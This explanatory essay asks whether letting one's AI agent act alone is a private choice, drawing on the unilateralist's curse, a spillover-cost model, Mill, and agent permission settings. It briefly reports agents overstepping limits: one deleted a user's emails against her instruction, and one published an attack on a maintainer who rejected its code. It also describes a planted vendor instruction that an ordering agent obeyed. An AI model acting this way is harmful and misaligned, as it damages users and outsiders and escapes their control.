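# Whether granting autonomy to one's own AI agent is a shared-consequence decision

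## What a user decides when an AI agent may act alone

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. The person or organisation using it decides which of those actions it may take without asking first. When the agent makes a mistake, it may harm that user or people who had no part in the decision.

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's accounts and files. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. The same month Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code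 from another OpenClaw agent. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him, as Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Yue lost her own email to an agent she had set up, while Shambaugh, who hadn't set up an agent, had his reputation attacked by a stranger's. The two cases raise the question of whether letting one's own agent act unchecked is a private decision, like choosing how to file one's papers, or one whose consequences other people share and in which they might reasonably want a say.

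### Users, providers and non-users

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as a system with tools it can use to act. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues add in *Agents of Chaos* that an agent plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. Both definitions distinguish agents from chatbots that only produce text. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it, but an agent has usually already acted by the time anyone reads about its mistake.

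The *user* is the person or organisation that sets an agent its tasks and decides what it may do without asking. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model or the agent product. A *non-user* is anyone affected by the agent who did not deploy it and has no control over its permissions. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction between owner, provider and non-owner, but their non-owner interacts with the agent, which a non-user need not do. For example, someone whose home address is in a spreadsheet that another person's agent forwards may never learn that an agent was involved.

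These roles are not always easy to fill in. With Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, one company supplies both the model and the product. OpenClaw users bring a model from elsewhere, and the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, who later came forward anonymously, had switched between models from several companies, so that none of them saw everything the agent did. (Shambaugh reports this in a later post, of which the Longterm Wiki keeps a copy.)

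The user can also be an employer. By March 2026, companies were already letting agents send email, move files and change live systems, Axios reported in *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. On Claude's business plans, an administrator can let Claude search and summarise email but block it from sending any. Employees cannot override that block, so they set the tasks but only some of the permissions.

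### What the settings control

Granting an AI agent autonomy means letting it take a class of actions without the user approving each one. In practice, the user decides what the agent can reach, which actions need approval, whether it starts work on a timer, and how long it runs before anyone checks on it. Claude Cowork has settings for most of these, described below as of late November 2026.

Cowork users choose which folders on their computer to connect, and separately add connectors to services such as Gmail or Google Drive. Claude can read and write only in the connected folders, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* stresses that this limit no longer holds if the user lets Claude operate the computer directly, by clicking and typing. The guide also distinguishes tools that read from tools that write (creating a calendar invitation, deleting a file, running a command). Anthropic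 thinks the severity of a failure depends almost entirely on what Claude can see and what it is allowed to do.

OpenClaw has wider access by default and, on a personal machine, can reach all local files, passwords and services. Shapira and colleagues therefore put each of their agents on a separate virtual machine and let owners grant access piece by piece, for example read-only access to a calendar. Such isolation mostly protects the user. The operator behind the attack on Shambaugh had also used an isolated machine and separate accounts for the agent, which kept personal data away from it but did not protect Shambaugh.

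Approval is more intricate, because two settings combine. The user picks a mode for the task and also a permission for each connector tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out the combinations:

| Mode | Tool set to "Always allow" | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Always ask" | Tool set to "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Claude asks the user | Claude asks the user | Does not run |
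| Auto | Runs with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs unless an automated check flags the action as risky | Claude asks the user | Does not run |
| Skip | Runs | Runs | Claude asks the user | Does not run |

In Auto mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" normally runs without human approval. An automated check takes the user's place, and Anthropic acknowledges that this check can miss risky actions. A tool marked "Always allow" usually skips even the check. "Always ask" is the firmest way to keep a person involved short of blocking the tool, but it is still reaching users gradually and covers only the tool the user picked. Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool that is not set to "Always ask".

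Suppose a freelance bookkeeper wants a year of receipts sorted. She connects one folder, leaves Cowork in Auto mode and sets the Gmail sending tool to "Always ask". Claude can now rename, sort and rewrite files without her approval, except when it is about to delete something permanently, but it must ask her before sending any email. Without the "Always ask" setting, Claude could send email in Auto mode without asking her unless the automated check blocked it, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. She has therefore given her agent almost complete autonomy over the folder and hardly any over her email. If she has also connected Google Drive, information could still leave through file sharing, which the email setting does not restrict.

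Her case also shows a limit of the settings, which sort actions by tool and by risk but not by who would bear the loss. Letting an agent act freely in a local folder is mostly a private matter, but the receipts in her folder belong to her clients.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a wider range of modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six, ranging from one that lets the agent only read without asking to one that lets it do nearly everything without asking. Anthropic recommends the latter only for isolated machines. Auto mode comes closer than Cowork's menus to separating harm to the user from harm to other people. It applies the user's own rules first, then generally lets the agent read files and edit those inside the working folder. A second model, called a classifier, reviews most other actions before they run. According to Anthropic, the classifier by default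 blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which would chiefly hurt the user. It also blocks changes to shared infrastructure, commands on a shared computing cluster that would affect other people's jobs, and messages containing sensitive details that the user has not cleared for that recipient. Anthropic wrote these rules protecting non-users, but the user can lift some of the blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, so the provider and the user both decide how much protection non-users get.

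A limit typed into the conversation is weaker than any of these settings. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the software condenses it and can drop an instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said this had happened to her instruction that the agent ask for her approval. Anthropic warns that it can also happen in Claude Code and advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to use a rule in the settings.

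If a user never changes the permission setting, the provider's default determines how much an agent may do alone. When Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user had changed the setting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode from 14 August, and that Anthropic began extending that default to most Claude apps in late October. Anthropic justified the change partly by arguing that manual approval had become a reflex, with users accepting 97% of the prompts. People who had already chosen another default could keep it, and on Enterprise plans Cowork still mostly starts in Manual. A user may therefore have granted a good deal of autonomy in the autumn of 2026 by doing nothing. The choice is still the user's,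 since a click reverses it, but it is less deliberate than Yue's choice to connect an agent to her inbox.

### Timers and long runs

An agent on a schedule acts without a new request each time. Cowork users can schedule a task to run hourly, daily or weekly and give it its own approval mode. The task runs on Anthropic's servers, even when the user's computer is off, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. OpenClaw now creates a "Proactive check" during first set-up, which normally runs every 30 minutes and which the user can edit or delete, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

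Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered because the instruction contained no stopping point. Fixing this took several days of rewording. A user who is watching would catch such a fault within a message or two, but when an agent runs on a timer with nobody watching, the people receiving the replies are likely to find out before the user does. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that send messages or make purchases, and it holds users responsible for whatever their scheduled tasks do.

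Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile changed much more than the median, rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling somewhat. These figures predate the change of default and cover one product that programmers use, so they are a poor guide to how long agents run now. They suggest that the amount of autonomy varies widely between users of the same product. Experienced users also turned on full automatic approval more often than new ones.

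Running time is only a rough measure of what is at stake. An agent can spend an hour reorganising a folder and harm nobody, or send a harmful email in a second. Running time still matters because steps build on one another, so an early mistake in a long run can affect more of the work before the user comes back.

### Three separate questions

Whether an agent's freedom is its user's own business sounds like a single question, but it contains at least three.

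Whether the user's choice affects anyone else is a question of fact, and usually of degree. Yue's lost emails may have left a few correspondents waiting for replies, a small effect compared with her own loss. In Shambaugh's case, nearly all the harm fell on people outside the user's household.

Whether one user's choice fixes the outcome for everyone, whatever the other users do, is also a question of fact, but a much narrower one. Suppose a dozen colleagues share a confidential draft and each has an agent that can post to the web. Once any one agent publishes the draft, it is public, however cautious the other eleven colleagues are. Such situations can lead to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a harmful initiative to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can undertake it on their own judgement. Many harms to other people don't work this way. If a dozen agents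 each send a stranger one unwanted email, the stranger gets twelve, and each user who holds back reduces the number.

Facts alone can't settle whether other people should have a say in when a user's AI agent may act alone, because the answer also depends on what people owe one another and which decisions society leaves to individuals. If a shop's agent cuts prices overnight, it takes customers from the shop across the road, but few people would give the rival a vote on the price cut. Similarly, an author whose agent posts the last chapter of her unpublished novel has fixed the ending for every reader, but the decision to post it was still hers.

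People can also have a say in how someone else's agent works when that agent alone has little effect on them. No single agent's contribution would overwhelm matplotlib's maintainers, but many contributions together are a burden. Partly to spare its volunteers, the project requires a human in the loop for new code, which gives the maintainers some say in how other people's agents work within the project. Shambaugh could reject the agent's code under that rule, but he had no control over what it then posted on its own blog.

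## The unilateralist's curse and the conditions it needs

The colleagues with the confidential draft face a small version of a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their example, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate aerosols into the air, and each considers whether doing so would be good overall. Nineteen decide that it would not, but one decides that it would and goes ahead, lowering the average temperature by almost a degree for everybody.

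The nation with the most favourable estimate makes the decision, and the most favourable of twenty estimates is likely to be too favourable. None of the nations in this example is selfish, and the one that acts may be right and need not be more careless than the rest.

Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's curse. If several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to pay too much, even when the average estimate is about right. But the bidder wants a bargain for herself, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that every nation is trying to do what is best for all.

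### The model

The decision-makers in the model are people, firms or states. Bostrom and colleagues call them "agents", as economists do, but "actors" is less likely to be confused with AI agents.

Each of N actors can undertake the same initiative, whose true value to everyone is V*. If V* is negative, the initiative does more harm than good. Each actor sees only an estimate of V*, equal to V* + d, where d is that actor's judgement error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and come from a distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.

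When the initiative is harmful, an actor undertakes it only if the error is large enough to hide the harm, meaning larger than −V*. The chance that one actor avoids this mistake is F(−V*). The chance that all N avoid it is that number multiplied by itself N times, which leaves

P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of −1 then means a harm about as large as a typical error, and −3 means a harm three times as large.

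| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts if V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts if V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.135% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.54% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 74% |

If twenty well-meaning actors could each take a mildly harmful action, and each would judge it correctly about five times out of six, at least one will almost certainly take it. When an initiative is good, having more actors makes the right outcome more likely. At V* = +1, a single actor goes ahead 84% of the time, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is 99.9%.

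The actors in this model underestimate the value as often as they overestimate it, and the average of twenty estimates would typically miss the true value by only about 0.2. But the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken, and on average the highest of twenty is almost 1.9 above the true value. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why large groups of fairly competent voters tend to reach the right answer.

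Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in an earlier working paper that the chance of a mistake approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless errors have an upper limit smaller than the harm, in which case nobody ever acts. For example, if no actor ever overestimates by more than 2, an initiative with a value of −3 will not happen even with a million actors. The normal distribution has no such limit, and the figures for V* = −3 depend on its extreme tail, where real judgements may not follow a bell curve. Those figures are therefore much less reliable than the figures for V* = −1.

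### How cautious an actor should be

An actor who knows about the curse can allow for it. Her decision changes the outcome only if nobody else acts, since otherwise the initiative happens anyway. So she should estimate what the initiative is worth assuming that everyone else has considered it and decided not to act. That would make her the most optimistic member of the group. Sensible bidders at auctions make the same allowance when they bid less than they think the item is worth.

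Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for in a simple case. They assume that the true values of initiatives and the errors in actors' estimates both follow a standard normal distribution. Each actor knows these distributions and the number of other actors, and acts only if her estimate exceeds a common threshold. The best threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four.

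Half of the variation in estimates is noise, so a lone actor who estimates a value of 0.54 should expect a true value of about 0.27, which still makes acting worthwhile. If there is a second actor who has held back, his estimate must have been below 0.54, which lowers the expected value to zero.

With four actors and a threshold of 1, the chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%. The threshold also lowers the chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth +1, from 99.9% to 94%.

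The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* goes further, arguing that the curse affects only actors who naively follow their own impression. It uses another example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which several scientists each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Suppose publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If all five scientists publish whenever their impression is favourable, one scientist's choice matters only when the other four have unfavourable impressions. Even if her own impression is favourable, the chance that publication is good is then 1 in 28, so she should not publish.

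But the other scientists can reason in the same way. If they would all stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence and should trust her own impression again. The scientists can avoid this circular reasoning if each one with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time. In a group of fifteen, the right frequency is about 15%. A harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of being published, compared with almost 99% if everyone follows their impression, and adding more scientists hardly changes the 43%. The group also fails to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in either direction less than 2% of the time.

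So rational actors escape the near-certainty of a mistake, but they still do far worse than actors who talk to one another. The evidence on whether real people reason this way is mixed. The post cites research that found firms bidding quite rationally in US federal auctions, but people in laboratory experiments have done less well. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces the average bids from experiments that Holt and Sherman ran in 1994. In a version designed to produce a winner's curse, people bid 3.78 on average, when a fully rational bidder would have offered about 3.00. In a version without the curse they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00, so the overbidding came from not allowing enough for what winning implied, rather than from a general eagerness to bid. Firms that bid in many auctions get practice at this, but someone deciding once about a new technology does not.

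Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations, since they can rarely put exact numbers on values. They propose a broader *principle of conformity*, which says that well-meaning actors in these situations should become less willing to act alone, by the amount expected to remove the group's bias. Actors can do this by pooling what they know, voting, deferring to existing laws and customs, or letting one member of the group decide. Even a rule that the tallest decides would work in the model, because the tallest actor is no more optimistic than anyone else. American microbiologists acted in line with the principle in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

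Bostrom and colleagues leave open the harder question of who should vote. Suppose two of the three actors able to undertake an initiative favour it, while nearly all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve it. But outsiders may lack the information they need to judge. If the decision is whether to release a dangerous discovery, briefing the public on it would release it.

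### When one actor can block

Giving everyone a veto does not solve the problem, because the same mathematics applies with the sign reversed when any one actor can spoil an initiative that needs everybody. Bostrom and colleagues use an example from Norse mythology, in which the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Only the giantess Þökk refused, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

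When every actor must consent, the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome. With standard normal errors, an initiative worth +1 that needs the consent of twenty well-meaning actors has a 96.8% chance of failing, the same figure as before. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can fail this way, and so can a United Nations Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Many real vetoes, though, have more to do with national interest than with honest misjudgement. Weakest-link outcomes are also different, because a shared system can fail when one participant's protection fails, without anyone deciding to block anything.

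### Five conditions

Bostrom and colleagues don't set out their argument as a checklist, but it rests on four assumptions, and a further circumstance makes the curse worse:

1. One actor is enough to bring the outcome about for everyone.
2. The value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it.
3. The actors are aiming at the common good.
4. Their judgement errors are at least partly independent.
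5. The effect is hard to undo. (The curse does not strictly need this.)

**One actor is enough.** A *one-suffices outcome* happens to everyone as soon as any single actor causes it. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, contrasts cutting emissions, which takes a huge collective effort, with releasing reflective particles into the stratosphere, which is so cheap that one state could do it alone. If one nation is too optimistic about the benefits of cutting emissions, it cuts its own by too much, but the global total changes only a little because it also depends on all the other nations. With the particles, the nation that wants the most cooling decides for everyone. There must also be more than one actor able to cause the outcome. If only one nation had the technology, it could still misjudge the benefits, but the decision would not fall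 to the most optimistic of several nations.

**The value does not depend on who acts.** For example, it makes little difference who publishes the design of a hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff pieced the design together and printed it in the late 1970s, although the four governments thought to know it had all kept it secret. When the value varies with the actor, two actors can disagree about whether to act without either being mistaken, because the initiative may be good if one of them takes it and bad if the other does.

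Another of their examples fits this condition less well than it first appears. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a couple of dozen rabbits from England, and their descendants devastated much of the country's farmland. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a clear case of harmful unilateral action, because many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) used genetic evidence to confirm that Austin's release caused the invasion. Of the 62 mainland rabbits they sampled, 57 belonged to one closely related group, which they traced to his consignment.

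But settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788. Those were mostly domestic animals, which either died out in the wild or didn't spread. Austin's had wild ancestry, which Alves and colleagues think made them better suited to the land. So it mattered a great deal who released rabbits, because settlers had different kinds. The earlier releases gave them good evidence that a few more tame rabbits would be harmless, but very little evidence about rabbits like Austin's.

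The condition fails more plainly in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to the race to build artificial general intelligence. In the paper, each developer believes that its rivals are less careful about safety, and hurries to finish before them. The developers may agree about the technology's value in general, but each thinks it would be good if it came first itself and dangerous if a rival did. By the paper's analysis, this race is harmful, but a developer in it would not be reassured to learn that its rivals had all judged the project worthwhile.

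**The actors aim at the common good.** The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission might allow a bomb of enormous power, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, fearing that Germany was working on one, and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but he had based his decision on what he judged best for the world.

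Much harm to other people has causes other than the unilateralist's curse. In a note to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the curse from cases in which the actors are self-interested. A self-interested actor can do the wrong thing for society because her interests conflict with the common good or because she overestimates what she will gain. Either can happen without a group of well-meaning people whose most optimistic member decides the outcome.

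If everyone learned the initiative's true value to society, a well-meaning actor who had overestimated it would stop, but a factory owner who saves money by polluting a river would continue, because he was never mistaken about the pollution's effects. His case is an ordinary spillover, in which a decision harms people who did not make it. Better information and group deliberation can prevent the curse, but they do little for the people downstream unless the owner also has a reason to care about them, such as a fine or a claim for damages.

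Misjudgments and conflicts of interest can lead to similar outcomes. Economists call a nation that sets the temperature for everyone a "free driver". *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2024) models the free driver as the country that gains most from cooling, and no country in the model misjudges anything. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Tavoni and colleagues, 2020) reports laboratory experiments in which participants who preferred different amounts of cooling deployed more than was best for the group and left it worse off. The outcome resembles that of the twenty well-meaning nations, but the cause was a conflict of interest. Motives in real cases are often mixed. Austin thought his rabbits would do little harm and "might provide a touch of home", but he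 also wanted something to hunt.

**The errors are at least partly independent.** If twenty nations all take their estimate from the same flawed climate model, they make the same error and in effect form one actor. At V* = −1, the chance of a mistake is then 15.9%, compared with 96.8% if their errors are independent. Most groups fall between these two cases. If half the variance in each nation's error comes from a source shared by all twenty, the chance is about 65%.

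Shared errors weaken the curse but don't improve the group's judgement. When the common source is too optimistic, all twenty nations want to go ahead, so a vote among them cannot correct the mistake. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post that argues against the idea, says that if 90% of a population take their opinion on a topic from one guru, that majority amounts to a single judgement, and the dissenting 10% may have better evidence if they reached their view separately.

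**The effect is hard to undo.** A magazine cannot unpublish a bomb design. The cooling in the geoengineering example is easier to reverse because, as McEvoy and colleagues note, it fades quickly once a country stops releasing particles. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a milder form of the curse remains even when actors can reverse the effect. Undoing it still wastes resources, the harm may occur before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may end up in a damaging struggle to counteract one another. Abatayo and colleagues found something similar when they let participants counteract one another's cooling, which led to heavy losses and very unequal payoffs.

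### Has acting alone done more harm than good?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history is not obviously full of cases in which people would have done better to defer to the majority, as it should be if the curse is real and common. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. In their working paper, they grant that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have dropped his case for a sun-centred system when the Church admonished him, and they call this "embarrassing". Similarly, most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret US documents on the Vietnam War, presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway, and few of his admirers would want him to have consulted his colleagues first.

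Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. The curse may also have helped societies that were too deferential. If scholars were far too reluctant to contradict authority, a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of dissent. Or humanity may have been lucky. In the working paper, they argue that luck could explain so many good outcomes because these were in effect one large, successful bet on science and innovation rather than many separate bets.

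These explanations have different practical consequences. If the good record was luck, actors today should become more cautious. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference that still exists, removing the curse alone would make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this deference has weakened, at least in science, now that researchers win prizes for originality.

In a LessWrong post, Hornbein (2020) thinks that people who would act alone are still held back by conformity and group loyalty, by institutions that punish dissent, and above all by the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things. He thinks a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. His examples of beneficial unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.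 He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but he thinks the dangers there are already well understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of them. In his view, people who want to stop an action should argue from the specific harm it would do.

His examples are weaker evidence than they look, because he chose them for turning out well, so they cannot show how often acting alone does. Several also don't meet the curse's conditions. Schindler and Tubman were defying people who wanted something monstrous, whereas the curse concerns the most optimistic members of a group with shared aims. Another commenter on the post makes the same objection to the cases of Galileo and Ellsberg, whose opponents had different values or something to hide. If that is right, these cases don't count against the curse, but they do show that its assumption of a common purpose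 seldom holds in famous disputes.

Hornbein's advice to argue from specific harms is sound, but it helps least when the actors disagree about the harm itself. If a nation has weighed the specific risks of aerosols and found them acceptable, it still learns something from the fact that nineteen others weighed the same risks and found them unacceptable.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but doubts that it matters everywhere, because societies have built institutions that contain such problems. For example, a researcher might find a promising malaria drug by computer screening, which also warns of possible side effects. Many rival researchers might find the same molecule, and the most optimistic is likely to put it forward. She should still do so, because the drug will go through years of trials designed to find side effects. Likewise, a market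 needs entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Most of them will be wrong, mainly at their own and their investors' expense, but the few who are right benefit everyone.

Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention where no such safeguards exist. He names three areas: small risks of extreme harm, which institutions rarely get a chance to learn from; activities that governments regulate badly, as they did when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s; and new technologies. He worries more about very large technology companies than small ones, because they can release a product to a great many people at once, and a popular product is hard to regulate away even if it harms a large group. In 2016, he thought future artificial intelligence would belong to all three areas, though the systems of that time did not.

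## Dividing the expected harm between the user and everyone else

Someone who lets an AI agent act alone is mostly risking her own money, as Armstrong's entrepreneurs are, only if she pays for most of the agent's mistakes.

### A decision rule

Suppose a user is deciding whether to let her agent take a class of actions without her approval. Let b be what she gains by it, which is mostly saved time. Let q be the chance of a serious error, h_u the loss that such an error would cause her, and h_o the loss it would cause other people. If she considers only herself, she grants autonomy when

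b > q·h_u

Counting everyone, granting it is worthwhile only when

b > q·(h_u + h_o)

The term she leaves out, q·h_o, is the expected spillover, which economists call an externality. The *spillover share* is the fraction of the expected harm from an agent's errors that falls on non-users. If there is only one kind of error, it is h_o / (h_u + h_o).

When an agent can make several kinds of error, the spillover share also depends on how likely each one is. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of destroying $1,000 worth of the user's files and a 0.1% chance of leaking records, which would cost her clients $9,000. The expected harm is $10 to her and $9 to them, so the spillover share is about 47%, even though the leak would do nine times as much damage as losing the files.

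Suppose autonomy is worth $50 to the user, the chance of a serious error is 1%, and the error would do $10,000 of harm in total. The expected harm is $100, twice what she gains. Whether she grants autonomy depends on how much of that harm she would bear herself.

| Spillover share | User's expected loss | User's expected net result | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | −$50 | −$50 |
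| 25% | $75 | −$25 | −$50 |
| 50% | $50 | $0 | −$50 |
| 75% | $25 | +$25 | −$50 |
| 90% | $10 | +$40 | −$50 |

If autonomy is worth $50 to a user and the total expected loss is $100, she rightly declines when she bears all the harm. Once more than half of it falls on others, she accepts, although the total expected loss is still $100. The threshold depends on what she gains. If autonomy were worth $90 to her, she would accept as soon as others bore more than a tenth of the harm.

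A single user can cause this bad outcome without misjudging anything. Like a factory owner who pollutes a river, she knows what harm she risks, so this is a spillover problem rather than a case of the unilateralist's curse.

The two problems can still combine. Suppose others bear 40% of the harm and the user thinks the chance of an error is 0.8% when it is really 1%. If she knew the correct chance, she would expect to lose $60 and would decline. If she misjudged the chance but bore all the harm herself, she would expect to lose $80 and would also decline. With both problems, she expects to lose $48 and goes ahead.

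Real users are seldom entirely selfish. At a spillover share of 75%, a user who valued a stranger's dollar at just half of her own would put the expected harm at $62.50 and decline. But she can only weigh harm she has thought of, and it is easy to overlook people whose details are in her files.

A decision's importance depends on the amount of expected harm to others as well as the spillover share. If an agent sends a colleague a duplicate calendar invitation, nearly all the harm falls on the colleague, but they lose only a few seconds.

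### When other people benefit

An agent's work can also help people who had no part in deploying it. If g is the expected benefit to others, autonomy is worthwhile when

b + g > q·(h_u + h_o)

A user who ignores everyone else will sometimes grant too little autonomy. For example, a user might gain $50 from granting autonomy and face an expected loss of $100, all of it her own. If her agent would also answer neighbours' questions about a community garden, which is worth $80 to them, she still declines, although she and her neighbours together would come out $30 ahead. Self-interested users grant too little autonomy when the benefit to others, g, is larger than the expected harm to them, q·h_o, and too much when the benefit is smaller.

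Some experimental evidence suggests that other people can gain when someone delegates to an AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game, each player could hand their moves to an AI delegate. In other games, the AI only gave advice or commented on a player's own idea. Players who made all their own offers in the delegate games gained 21.6% more than players in games without AI, and slightly more than those who used the delegate. Yet only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate if they played again, compared with 44% for the adviser.

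This is weak evidence for a benefit to others. The gain was not statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and the players who chose to play by hand may have been better bargainers. In the adviser games, players who made their own offers gained nothing, although the AI's advice led to about as many good trades. The preferences also don't show that people were neglecting a benefit to others, since those who turned down AI help mostly talked about trust and control.

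Sometimes the users bear most of the harm. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a game in which AI agents and people chose between two roads. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44, as people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. If each agent had been driving for a user, the users would have had the longer journeys. The comparison doesn't show whether the five people travelled faster than they would have without any agents on the road.

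### What counts as harm to others

Estimating h_o requires deciding which effects on other people count as harm. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill addressed the broader question of how far society may control what a person does. He thought a person should be free to act, and take the consequences, when her conduct affects only herself or affects others only if they choose to be affected. Others may advise her or avoid her company, but no more. Once her conduct damages other people's interests, society may consider whether to interfere.

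Mill himself raised the objection that no person is "an entirely isolated being", and that someone who ruins himself also hurts the people who depend on him and sets a bad example. The objection applies easily to AI agents. A user whose agent deletes her own files may miss a deadline and have to ask colleagues for copies.

Mill admitted all this, but he denied that every such effect makes conduct other people's business. He thought conduct becomes their business when it breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to someone, or when it causes definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to an individual or the public. A man who can't pay his debts because he spent extravagantly wrongs his creditors by not paying them, and the wrong would be the same if he had lost the money in a prudent investment. Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but wouldn't punish anyone just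 for being drunk. Any remaining injury to society is "merely contingent", and Mill thought society could bear it for the sake of freedom.

By this reasoning, a tenant whose agent loses her savings on the stock market has wronged her landlord only if she then fails to pay the rent. If the agent deletes files and her colleagues have trouble finding copies, that inconveniences them but hardly entitles them to a say in how she runs her agent. Other effects are harder to classify.

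**A rival who loses a sale.** A shop loses money when its neighbour's agent undercuts it, but Mill held that harm to others is not always enough to justify interference, though it is necessary. Anyone who wins a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and society gives the losers no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. The rival's loss also overstates the net harm, because much of it goes to customers as lower prices. Anyone who counts that loss in h_o should count the customers' savings in g.

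Fraud changes this. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a manufacturer whose agent may reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page includes an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the manufacturer has overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. The rival has also lost forty chances to sell, this time because of deceit, so its loss belongs in h_o. The vendor committed the fraud, but the manufacturer let it affect forty orders by allowing the agent to order unchecked for a month.

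Automated mail from an agent does each annoyed recipient a real but tiny harm, even when the agent works as intended, so q is close to 1. If deleting a message takes ten seconds and people value their time at $30 an hour, each message costs its recipient about eight cents, and ten thousand messages cost more than $800. Mill thought that when conduct is inconsiderate but violates no one's rights, other people may condemn it but the law should not punish it. That seems about right for one message, but it is less convincing for ten thousand, when the sender saves a few dollars and each recipient loses too little to be worth a complaint.

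Suppose the user's sister has emailed her about being diagnosed with an illness. If the agent deletes the email, the user loses a message. If it quotes the email in a reply to somebody else, the sister loses her privacy, and the spillover share for that error is close to 100%. Although the inbox belongs to the user, the secret belongs to her sister, who is the sort of identifiable person Mill had in mind. The user could remove most of this risk by requiring approval before the agent sends anything, while still letting it sort and delete email without approval.

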